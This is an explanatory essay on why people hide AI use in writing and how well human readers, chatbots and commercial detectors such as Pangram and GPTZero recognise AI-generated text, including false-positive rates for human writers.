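Some people seem to hide AI use even when nobody can trace the answer to them. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 University of Chicago students for *Underreporting of AI use*, a 2026 conference paper. About 60 per cent said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90 per cent of their peers did. Because the students are one another's peers, the two figures should roughly match if the answers are accurate.

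The researchers attribute the gap mainly to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make us look good. In a second survey, they asked 98 undergraduates to explain the result. Most pointed to shame and to worries about seeming incompetent, according to *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, the university's account of the work. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, reports that respondents compared admitting AI use to admitting to being "lazy", and that one suggested students feared expulsion.

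However, the students may have overestimated how much their peers used AI, because they hear about ChatGPT constantly and see it open on other people's screens. The wording of the question may also matter, since The Hechinger Report describes the 90 per cent as the share who believed that "the average student" used AI. If that was the question, nearly everyone could have correctly answered yes even if only 60 per cent of students used AI, because most students would then be users. The survey is good evidence that students find AI use embarrassing, but the 30-point gap doesn't reliably measure how many lied.

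A list experiment asks respondents about themselves without making them admit to anything in particular. Half of them see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I have cheated with a chatbot". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates. The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter on academic dishonesty, describes a Japanese study in which indirect questions produced a rate of cheating with ChatGPT nearly three times as high as direct questions did. Both studies asked about cheating, which students have stronger reasons to hide than permitted use.

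In *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, a Chicago Booth Review podcast, Imas agreed with the interviewer that employees whose bosses want them to use AI might instead exaggerate how much they use it.

### When concealment pays

The incentive can be set out as an inequality. Suppose that someone has already used AI. Let *D* be the loss from admitting it, *E* the loss if somebody else exposes it, and *q* the chance of exposure, with both losses measured against hiding it successfully. Concealment then costs *q* × *E* on average, so it pays when

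*qE* < *D*, or equivalently *q* < *D*/*E*.

If the penalty for admitting AI use (*D*) is 1 and the penalty for being caught hiding it (*E*) is 2, concealment has the lower expected penalty while the chance of exposure is below one half. At a 30 per cent chance, the expected penalty is 0.6 for hiding and 1 for admitting. At 70 per cent, the expected penalty for hiding rises to 1.4, which is worse than admitting. Schilke and Reimann's experiments support the assumption that *E* is larger than *D*, but the ratio of 2 is only an illustration. If exposure were only slightly worse than admission, concealment would have the lower expected penalty unless discovery was almost certain.

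A better detector raises *q*, the chance of exposure. If *q* rises from 30 to 60 per cent, it passes the threshold, which is still one half, so the writer in the example should switch to admitting AI use. Penalties and attitudes change the threshold itself.

| Situation | *D* | *E* | Concealment pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Extra penalty of 2 for concealment only | 1 | 4 | 25% |
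| Readers mind an honest admission half as much | 0.5 | 2 | 25% |
| Extra penalty of 2 for any AI use, admitted or not | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The last row shows how a ban can backfire. When an institution punishes AI use itself, people who confess lose nearly as much as people it catches, so anyone who has already broken the rule has more reason to hide it. An applicant to the public policy programme who admitted that a chatbot had written an essay would presumably lose the place, just like an applicant who was caught. A rule that permits AI use but punishes hiding it makes concealment less attractive.

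A ban can still discourage people from using AI. Suppose AI help is worth 0.8 to a writer, with *D* at 1, *E* at 2 and the chance of exposure at 60 per cent. Using AI and admitting it leaves the writer 0.2 worse off, and using it secretly leaves them 0.4 worse off on average, so the writer does best not to use it. In this case, enforcement makes no-AI claims more accurate without producing any more disclosures. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) develops a fuller model of an online platform that requires creators to label AI content, detects it imperfectly and penalises those who don't comply. In that model, compulsory disclosure works best when AI quality is intermediate. At low quality, the rule mainly discourages use without making the content more valuable, and at high quality, the disclosure penalty and the cost of enforcement discourage use that would have improved the content.

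Few people will do this calculation explicitly, and those who do must guess at *q*. Many dislike lying enough to be honest even when concealment would benefit them, so a weakly enforced rule hurts scrupulous people most. Schilke and Reimann (2026) make a similar point and recommend that any compulsory disclosure come with "robust enforcement" so that those who comply don't bear the penalty alone.

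### Why silence does not give AI users away

A classic argument in economics suggests that concealment should fail even without detectors or penalties. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, and economists call the process it describes unravelling. Suppose that five sellers have goods worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that each can prove the value of their goods or stay silent. If all five stay silent, buyers can't tell them apart and will pay the average, which is 3. The sellers with goods worth 4 and 5 do better by proving it. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 2, so the seller with goods worth 3 also proves their value. That lowers the average to 1.5, which gives the seller with goods worth 2 a reason to do the same. Only the seller with goods worth 1 has no reason to prove it, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's goods are worth 1.

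If the economic theory of voluntary disclosure applied to writing, authors who had used no AI would prove it, those who had used a little would then prove that it was only a little, and readers could safely assume the worst about everyone else. The tiny disclosure rates in journals suggest that almost none of this happens. The theory requires information that buyers can check, and *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) treats this assumption as central. Under it, a seller can stay silent but cannot pass off goods worth 1 as goods worth 5.

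Writers who used AI can say they didn't, since most no-AI claims are easy to make and hard to verify. Honest authors therefore cannot distinguish themselves by making one, and the unravelling that would turn silence into a sign of AI use never begins. Writers can prove only that they did use AI, by publishing their chat transcripts, and the disclosure penalty discourages them from doing so.

Even reliable proof might not be enough if providing it was burdensome. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full unravelling is possible only if a sender's benefit from proving the information, rather than having readers assume the worst, is always at least as great as the burden of disclosing it. For a novelist, that burden might include recording months of work and letting a stranger inspect the drafts. Some authors who used no AI would reasonably refuse, so readers could no longer assume that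 an author who offered no proof had used it.

### Honest reasons for saying nothing

Some people who don't disclose AI use don't think they are hiding anything. Ahmetoglu and colleagues found that researchers were unsure which uses of AI they should disclose, and several asked for guidance on what counts. One wanted "a clear threshold" and would mention AI only "if it was substantial". Someone who applies that standard may never consider whether to conceal a few sentences that AI rephrased. Others will have forgotten what AI contributed. As the memory experiment showed, people often recall a chatbot's idea as their own after putting it into their own words, and an author who fills in a disclosure form months after starting a paper has had time to make the same mistake.

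Innocent and self-interested reasons for concealing AI use can be hard to tell apart, even for the person who has them. The participants who preferred to keep their statements general or to leave out minor uses were also worried about how readers would react. When a rule about "substantial" use is vague, a writer can settle on a definition that excludes their own case and not feel dishonest.

People who fill in a disclosure form can also get it wrong. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how creators credit AI on social media, describes a participant who selected "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. The study treats this as an inconsistency rather than evidence of deceit. It also warns of deliberate half-truths, such as an uploader who admits only to removing a small object from a picture that AI generated entirely. Someone who does this may gain a reputation for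 openness while hiding how much of the picture AI made.

Heavier penalties and better detectors will do little to change the behavior of people who don't think they have anything to disclose, because they aren't weighing the expected penalty for concealment against the drawbacks of disclosure. A form with separate questions about using AI for grammar, translation, ideas and drafting would help more, especially if authors fill it in while they still remember what they did.

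## Can readers recognise AI writing themselves?

A reader who doubts a no-AI claim often has no evidence beyond a feeling that the prose sounds like a chatbot. In experiments, people who seldom write with LLMs do little better than chance at recognising AI writing. Some people who write with LLMs all the time are surprisingly accurate.

### Guessing from the wrong cues

The best-known evidence on ordinary readers predates ChatGPT. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether job-seekers' profiles, dating profiles and descriptions of Airbnb hosts were written by a person or a language model. In the three main experiments they were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and neither a bonus for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped much.

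The participants agreed with one another more often than chance would predict because they relied on the same cues, most of which were unreliable. They took grammatical mistakes and long words as signs of AI, though both were more typical of the human profiles. They also took first-person pronouns and talk of family as signs of a human writer, though neither helped to tell the two apart. Nonsense and repetition did indicate AI, and a simple rule based on those two cues would have been right 58.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then selected AI profiles that fitted people's idea of human writing. Participants judged 65.7 per cent of these to be human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles that people had written.

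Later studies of untrained readers give similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers in Germany recognised 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found no reliable difference in how 1,054 people rated human- and machine-written news, but about 98 per cent of the items were machine-written, which weakens the result. If participants saw them in that proportion, fewer than 50 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human writing.

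### Readers who write with chatbots

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people which of 60 non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to the same headlines. Four of the five people never used LLMs for writing. They identified 57 per cent of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human ones for AI, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth, who edited LLM text every day, made almost no mistakes.

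The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well. The five readers judged 300 articles, half of them AI-written, without training or feedback. Some of the later articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model that was new at the time. The researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased in one batch, and in another they told o1-pro to avoid the signs the readers had said they looked for. The majority verdict was wrong on only one article, written by o1-pro, which three of the five readers took for human.

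| Reader | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly called AI | o1-pro articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 93% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 88% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 8% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 98% |

Reader 3 was good at recognising articles by older models but identified only 5 of the 60 by o1-pro. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. Nobody told Reader 3 about the mistakes, so the reader could not learn from them. The majority verdict stayed accurate because the other readers looked at different things, such as how natural the quotations sounded.

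Each article was either professional journalism or entirely AI-generated, so the test didn't measure how well the five would do with AI-edited text or with the prose of someone writing in a second language.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with the models of 2026, so it is unclear whether readers still have this skill. The newer evidence is indirect. *StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by people and by five LLMs on 304 narrative features. Software could still separate human stories from AI ones after an edit had removed differences of style, scoring 93.9 per cent on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. The models' stories therefore still have something in common, but a program that measures hundreds of features in a 5,000-word story may detect differences that a person would miss.

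Writers who want to hide AI use may also adapt. Tabach (*Can Humans Detect AI?*, 2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned half of them that a detector would scan the result. Judges then saw one piece from each group and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54 per cent of the time. The effect is small, and with so few writers it could reflect a few unusually good or bad pieces.

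### The main cues, and why people write that way too

The readers in Russell and colleagues' study explained every verdict, and 53 per cent of the explanations mentioned vocabulary. Chatbots overuse certain words, as in this invented sentence: "The festival stands as a vibrant testament to the town's enduring heritage." But LLMs learned such phrases from people, and tourist brochures were full of them long before 2022. Even the practised readers sometimes mistook a human journalist's writing for AI output because it contained a word like "crucial" or "delve".

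The telltale words also change. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which volunteer editors compiled from thousands of suspect edits, lists 19 typical words for the period from 2023 to mid-2024. For text from mid-2025 onwards, it lists only four (emphasizing, enhance, highlighting and showcasing), along with boasting about media coverage. "Delve" had become much rarer by then. A reader who still relies on the signs from 2023 would now miss a good deal of AI text and would still suspect people who like to use "delve".

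Sentence patterns came up in 36 per cent of the explanations. One is a contrast that denies something nobody had claimed, as in "The bakery isn't just a shop, it's a meeting place." Another is listing things in threes. A third adds a vague comment to a plain fact, as in "The bridge opened in 1932, highlighting the town's growing importance." Speechwriters and advertisers have used the first two for generations, and the third is common in student essays, where writers feel they must explain why every fact matters.

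AI text can also be suspiciously tidy. For example, an article about a small museum might have sections of equal length, a paragraph beginning "Despite its success, the museum faces several challenges", and a hopeful ending. But schools teach a similar structure, and a funding application may require it, so human writing can have it too.

Invented references are stronger evidence because a reader can check them. Suppose an article cites "Hartley (2019), The Social Life of Allotments", with volume and page numbers, but the journal never published it. LLMs often produce such references. People also garble citations or copy them unchecked from other bibliographies, but they less often produce a complete, plausible reference to an article that doesn't exist. Even if a chatbot invented the reference, the writer may have asked it only for sources and written every sentence themselves. The Wikipedia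 editors similarly say that a web link with a tag naming ChatGPT almost proves that somebody used ChatGPT, but not that it wrote the text. The tag would be enough to disprove a claim that no AI was used at all, but not a claim that none of the wording was AI-generated.

People disagree about what some cues mean. Russell and colleagues' readers associated dashes with human writers, whereas the Wikipedia editors count heavy use of em dashes as a sign of AI. The editors add that "No one is taking your em-dashes away", a line quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). They also warn that signs based on punctuation and formatting may mean little outside Wikipedia. They say one or two stock words may be coincidence, but many together in an edit made since 2022 are among the strongest signs. Most stylistic signs are not enough on their own for Wikipedia's fast-track deletion.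 The editors ask people not to simply remove the signs, because that hides the text's origin without correcting any false statements.

### Accusations in Amazon reviews

Outside experiments, readers decide for themselves when to question whether a text is AI-generated. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 38 (4.4 per cent) alleged AI authorship. The rate was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI, where three titles drew all 13 accusations, and below 6 per cent in each of the seven other categories. The sample includes only the most prominent critical reviews, so the proportion of all readers who suspect AI authorship could be quite different.

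An LLM identified the 38 accusations, but two turned out on closer reading not to be about AI. Of the other 36, eight rested mainly on prose style, seven rested mainly on shallow content, and seven offered no evidence. Only seven rested mainly on stronger evidence, such as AI-made pictures or an author who did not appear to exist. Four reviewers pointed to poor writing, including bad grammar, whereas the practised readers expected AI text to be grammatically perfect.

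Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13 per cent of those for books about AI also blamed AI, compared with 4.4 per cent of those for books on gardening, history and self-help. Books about AI may contain more AI text, or their readers may already have that explanation in mind. Dibia could not tell these explanations apart because there was no way to establish how any of the books had been written.

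However, two accusations were certainly wrong. One reviewer wrote in 2024 that "most of this book is either AI generated", and another complained in 2025 that a book read as if copied from ChatGPT. The books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. These reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic.

### Crediting people with the work we like

If readers blame AI for writing they dislike, they may also credit people with work they enjoy. The best evidence for this concerns pictures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 images was made by a human or by AI, and most then named a favourite. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent when others judged the same pictures. The gap was almost the same for AI-made favourites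 as for human-made ones. Among those who most disliked AI art, 37 per cent chose an AI-made favourite and believed a person had made it.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and judged the origin of each only after rating it. For each extra point on a seven-point quality scale, the percentage who thought a person had written the poem was 11.5 points higher. This misled them because they rated the AI poems higher on average, and they were right about the origin only 47.3 per cent of the time.

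Readers therefore seem to judge origin at least partly by quality. Beliefs about origin probably also affect judgements of quality, since other participants in the poetry experiment gave higher ratings when told that a named poet had written the poems. Neither dataset is enough to determine which effect is larger. A reader who loves a novel is likely to believe its no-AI claim for reasons that have little to do with who wrote it. Such belief is a poor safeguard because AI prose can win blind comparisons, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon report in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025).

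### How far style alone can take a reader

The Wikipedia editors estimate that heavy LLM users are right about 90 per cent of the time, and infer that an expert who tags ten pages as AI has probably made one mistake. This inference is roughly right only if about half of the pages the expert reads are AI-written. If 100 texts in 1,000 were AI-written, a single reader performing at the average rates of Russell and colleagues' five practised readers would catch 87 of them and wrongly accuse about 50 human writers, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. A reader without that experience would accuse about 520 writers, correctly in about 57 cases, which is hardly better than picking at random.

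Agreement among several practised readers is much better evidence, if they judge separately. By majority vote, the five readers labelled none of the 150 human-written articles as AI-generated, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true error rate of about 2 per cent. Each reading cost $2 in their study, so a publisher could more easily afford a panel for a disputed book than for every submission.

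The absence of suspicious signs is weaker evidence for a no-AI claim, because a writer can remove the signs or ask the model to avoid them. Style also reveals very little about where the ideas came from. Style is more informative when a reader can compare the text with the writer's earlier work. The Wikipedia editors treat a sudden change, such as unexpectedly flawless grammar, as a possible sign of AI, though a good copy-editor could cause the same change. They also consider someone less likely to be using a chatbot now if that person already wrote the same way before chatbots appeared.

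## How do AI-text detectors work, and how often do they accuse human writers?

A panel of practised readers costs too much to use on every submission, so people who want to check a no-AI claim usually use software. A detector calculates a score for a text and compares it with a threshold to label the text as human-written or AI-generated. Detectors calculate the score in several ways, and the share of human writers they wrongly flag ranges from almost none to nearly all.

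### Measuring how predictable the words are

The oldest detectors run the text through a language model and record the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. LLMs mostly choose likely tokens, so a similar model will usually assign high probabilities to their output. People more often choose words to which the model gives a low probability.

A common summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, describe loosely as the model's degree of "surprise". If the *n* tokens of a text have the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

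perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose a sentence begins "She opened the door and", and the model assigns the next three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.16, which gives a perplexity of about 1.8. Three less expected words, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, give a perplexity of 10, the same as if ten words had been equally likely each time. The detector flags a text when the text's perplexity falls below a cut-off.

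People write predictable prose too. The model learned its probabilities from human writing, so the stock phrases of a laboratory report will look predictable whoever typed them. More recent detectors of this type try to adjust for subject and style. One, Binoculars, compares how improbable the text is according to one model with how improbable another model's predictions would be according to that same model.

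Detectors that use different formulas can give very different results on the same text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors, with their published settings, on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. The four simplest predictability detectors flagged at least 99.8 per cent of the manuscripts, while Binoculars flagged almost none. A detector that flags nearly everything probably has its cut-off in the wrong place for that kind of text.

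### Training a classifier on pairs of texts

A classifier learns the difference between human and AI writing from labelled examples. Its developers collect texts that people wrote and have an LLM write a counterpart to each one, which Pangram calls a "synthetic mirror". The mirror of a 200-word toaster review should be another 200-word toaster review. Otherwise the classifier might learn to tell the texts apart by topic or length. During training, it scores each text, compares the score with the correct label and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. After many thousands of examples, it can score texts that were not in the training set.

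The developers can then retrain the classifier on its own mistakes. They run the first version over a much larger collection of old human writing, where every AI label must be wrong, and gather the texts it flagged. They generate new AI-written mirrors of those texts, add both to the training set and repeat the process. If the first version mistakes human-written recipes for AI text, they train the next one on many more of them, along with AI-written recipes. This can't correct mistakes on types of writing missing from the collection.

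Detectors need separate training examples of AI-edited text. For version 3 of its detector, Pangram had three LLMs edit news, reviews and other human writing, using 303 different instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". It labelled each result with the amount of AI editing, so the classifier could learn to estimate how much AI editing a text contains, as well as whether it contains any.

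### Asking a chatbot

People can also ask a chatbot who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 general-purpose models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model received one document, had no web access or other tools, and had to judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose.

The instructions asked the model to list observations, supporting each with a quotation and explaining whether it pointed to a person or an AI, how strongly, and why. The model then had to weigh the evidence, name the deciding factor, and estimate the AI's share of the ideas and of the wording, from 0 (all human) to 1 (all AI). Desai and colleagues counted a share of 0.5 or more as an AI verdict, so they did not count a human writer whose text received 0.4 as falsely accused.

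A casual question works less well than full instructions. When people had supplied the ideas and AI the wording, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol correctly attributed the ideas to a person 64 per cent of the time after a casual question and 97 per cent after the full instructions. The instructions made much less difference to its judgements about who wrote the wording.

Unlike a bare score, an explanation gives an accused writer something to dispute, but it may not show what produced the verdict. Desai and colleagues compared the explanations of three leading models in pairs. Each pair reached the same verdict on at least 96 per cent of documents but agreed far less often about which evidence was decisive.

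### How a threshold trades one error for the other

A detector gives each text a score, with higher scores meaning that AI authorship is more likely, and flags texts that score at or above a threshold. A human-written text that is flagged is a false positive, and an AI-written text that scores below the threshold is a false negative. Raising the threshold never increases the number of people accused, but it can let more AI text through. Either error rate is of little use without the other, because a program that never flags anything has no false positives but misses all AI-written text.

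Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured the false positive and false negative rates of three commercial detectors (GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram) and an old open-source one based on the RoBERTa model. Their corpus had 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four LLMs each wrote a matching set of 1,992 passages. The table gives the commercial detectors' false positive rates, from the shortest type of text to the longest.

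| Type of text | Average length in words | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.38% | 1.70% | 0.50% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.00% | 2.18% | 0.75% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| News articles | 460 | 1.00% | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.00% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Novel excerpts | 967 | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0.00% |

The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of the human-written passages as AI-generated, depending on the type of text. The commercial detectors did worst on reviews, which are short and so give a detector less evidence. Among the 160 passages of under 50 words, the false positive rate reached 3.3 per cent for GPTZero and 2.5 per cent for Pangram on restaurant reviews. Originality.ai gave no score for some of these passages, which is sensible when there is too little evidence.

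The results in the table overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and each type of text after seeing which texts were AI-written. Pangram's threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. An editor who doesn't already know the answers couldn't tune a detector this way. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.11 per cent and GPTZero flagged 0.71 per cent. But at that threshold Originality.ai missed 37 per cent of the passages by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed 2 per cent and GPTZero 3 per cent.

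### Fixing the limit on false accusations first

Raw thresholds are a poor basis for comparing detectors, since a score of 0.7 may mean quite different things on different detectors. Jabarian and Imas suggest that, before choosing a detector, an institution set a *policy cap*, the highest rate of false accusations it will accept. The institution then adjusts each detector's threshold until the false positive rate on a test set is within the cap, and compares how much AI text each one misses.

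The right cap on false accusations depends on their consequences for writers. A magazine that receives 5,000 human-written submissions a year and sets a cap of 0.5 per cent accepts up to 25 false accusations a year. That may be tolerable if an editor just rereads each flagged story, but it is hardly tolerable if the magazine publicly bans the writer.

This table shows the share of Claude Opus 4's passages that each detector missed under different caps.

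| Cap on false positives | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100% | 51.3% | 1.76% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 23.0% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 13.7% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 0.05% |

The trade-off is clearest with Originality.ai, which misses hardly any AI text when false positives are capped at 5 per cent, but nearly a quarter of it when the cap is 0.5 per cent. GPTZero is very good at a cap of 1 per cent and useless at 0.5 per cent, apparently because it gives most texts a score close to 0 or 1. Its false positive rate was 0.71 per cent at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The few human passages it wrongly flagged must have scored as high as the AI text, so the only way to clear them was to flag nothing.

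The corpus is too small to test the strictest cap, 0.01 per cent, which allows one false accusation in 10,000. A single mistake among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05 per cent, which was the actual rate for Originality.ai and Pangram in the first row. Even no mistakes would be compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.15 per cent.

The makers of these 2025 detectors have since replaced them. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), by the company's own developers, reports a false positive rate of 0.0041 per cent, or about one text in 24,000, for the version released in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the same three commercial products in 2026 and also concluded that they rarely flag human writing.

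### Chatbots compared with trained detectors

Desai and colleagues provide the largest recent comparison, which covers 72 models. They combined 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web pages and academic writing, then removed unclear cases and texts for which some of the models gave no answer. This left 36,427 documents. Because of the expense, only ten models judged the full collection, while all 72 judged a sample of 860 documents.

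One of the researchers, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs, and another, Jenna Russell, helped write Pangram's technical report. The company benefits from a test that makes its detector look nearly perfect, though it has less to gain from the study's main conclusion that general-purpose models now do as well for less money. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram cost $376.

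The table compares Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with Pangram 4.1 on wording, and with IdeaLens, a detector trained to judge ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Source of the wording | Documents | Carbon right about the wording | Pangram right about the wording | Carbon right about the ideas | IdeaLens right about the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 11,689 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
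| AI | Person | 50 | 100% | 96.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| AI | AI | 16,149 | 97.3% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 85.0% |
| Person | AI | 8,539 | 81.3% | not scored | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The detectors very rarely wrongly flagged the 9,687 English documents that Desai and colleagues were most confident humans had written. Pangram flagged the wording of none as AI-generated, Carbon flagged one, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about ten, or 0.1 per cent. Carbon did not attribute the ideas in any of the documents to AI.

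The 9,687 documents exclude another 2,002 human texts, including everything not in English and some web pages that might contain machine translation or an added AI summary. Carbon's overall accuracy on human writing implies about 35 wrong verdicts on wording, and all but one must have come from the excluded texts, which is a little under 2 per cent of that group. Some of these verdicts may be right, since some of the texts may contain machine-generated wording, but the near-zero error rate applies only to clean English prose.

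It also applies only to the best models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged the wording of 2.15 per cent of the 9,687 texts, or about 208 writers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model from July 2026, was wrong about the wording of 18 per cent of all 11,689 human documents. A teacher who pastes essays into whichever chatbot is free could therefore do far more harm than the headline results suggest.

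Chatbots have quickly become better at judging authorship. On the sample of 860, GPT-4o from 2024 was right about the wording 55 per cent of the time and about the ideas 54 per cent, averaged over the four combinations. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 94 and 97 per cent. Across 61 models, accuracy was closely related to general ability, so earlier advice that chatbots cannot do this task is out of date for the leading ones.

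### Mixtures of human and AI work

The results were weaker when the ideas and the wording came from different sources. Carbon recognised AI wording 81 per cent of the time when a person had the ideas and an LLM wrote or polished the prose. This is partly because the study used a very strict definition, counting any human text that had passed through an LLM as AI wording. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2 per cent of the words. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts because it applies the label "AI-assisted" only after a certain amount of editing. Their finding of equal accuracy on wording therefore covers only three of the four combinations of ideas and wording.

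The opposite mixture, AI ideas in a person's own words, is the one that people in the memory experiment most often mistook for entirely their own work. Carbon attributed the ideas to AI in 62 per cent of these texts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72 per cent, and Fable 5.2 in 49 of the 50, even though AI had written none of the sentences. But all 50 were short stories from one dataset, in which people retold a plot that a model had invented. These results do not show that software could recognise a single lemma borrowed from AI in a human proof, or one AI-suggested argument in an essay.

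The models might have done well because the public datasets were in their training data. To check this, Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories that people or AI models had written after the two models' training ended. Accuracy was no more than 3.4 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. The researchers also changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, in case the models were relying on dates. For the three leading models they tested, this changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt twice.

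Dates could still mislead Opus 5.5. On human work worded by AI, its accuracy in judging whether AI wrote the wording was 35 per cent instead of 80 when it cited an early date as evidence that the text predated LLMs.

### Second-language writers and other groups

Much of the concern about unfair detectors goes back to a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which forms a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, and when it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays,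 they flagged more.

Park and colleagues found that better English can now raise or lower the risk of a false positive, depending on the detector. They compared each manuscript before and after a native-speaking editor corrected it by hand. After editing, the false positive rate fell from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent for MAGE, a trained classifier, but rose from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent for Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable text is. An honest author who hires an editor could therefore become more likely to be accused. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study included no native-speaking authors, so it can't show whether either detector treats native and non-native speakers differently. It also tested no commercial detector.

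There is little published evidence on whether current commercial detectors wrongly flag people more often because of their language background, but what exists is encouraging. Desai and colleagues used a collection that includes 657 essays by people learning English. These were probably all among the 9,687 trusted human texts, in which case Pangram flagged none of them and Carbon flagged at most one. However, a detector with a true error rate of up to about 0.5 per cent could still flag none of 657 essays, and developers may have trained their detectors on publicly available essays. In Isley and colleagues' admissions study, GPTZero also flagged almost no applications from before ChatGPT, even though the programme attracted many international students.

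Translation is a bigger gap in the evidence. Pangram (2026) says that version 3.3 of its detector, released in May, reduced false positives on non-native English, but its announcement of that version also reports a slight increase on human writing that had been run through Google Translate. Desai and colleagues removed documents that they suspected were machine-translated, so we can infer little from their very low rates about someone who drafts an essay in Korean and translates it with software. Whether that counts as using AI depends on how the no-AI claim defines it.

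Genre can matter as much as language. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), researchers in 2023 found that detectors were especially likely to flag the literature reviews in academic papers, presumably because of their formulaic style. In medical informatics, false positive rates reached about 8 per cent for some types of journal. Pangram says its detector had difficulty with poetry until version 3.3. An institution would do better to test a detector on old examples of the writing it receives than to rely on a single advertised rate.

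Chambers and Kelley investigated complaints from autistic people that detectors disproportionately flag their writing. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI built to recognise text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. It flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 per cent from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words to remove the effect of length, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the researchers could only guess from the forum who was autistic. Predictable wording doesn't explain the difference, because posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable, as measured by perplexity. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a current detector.

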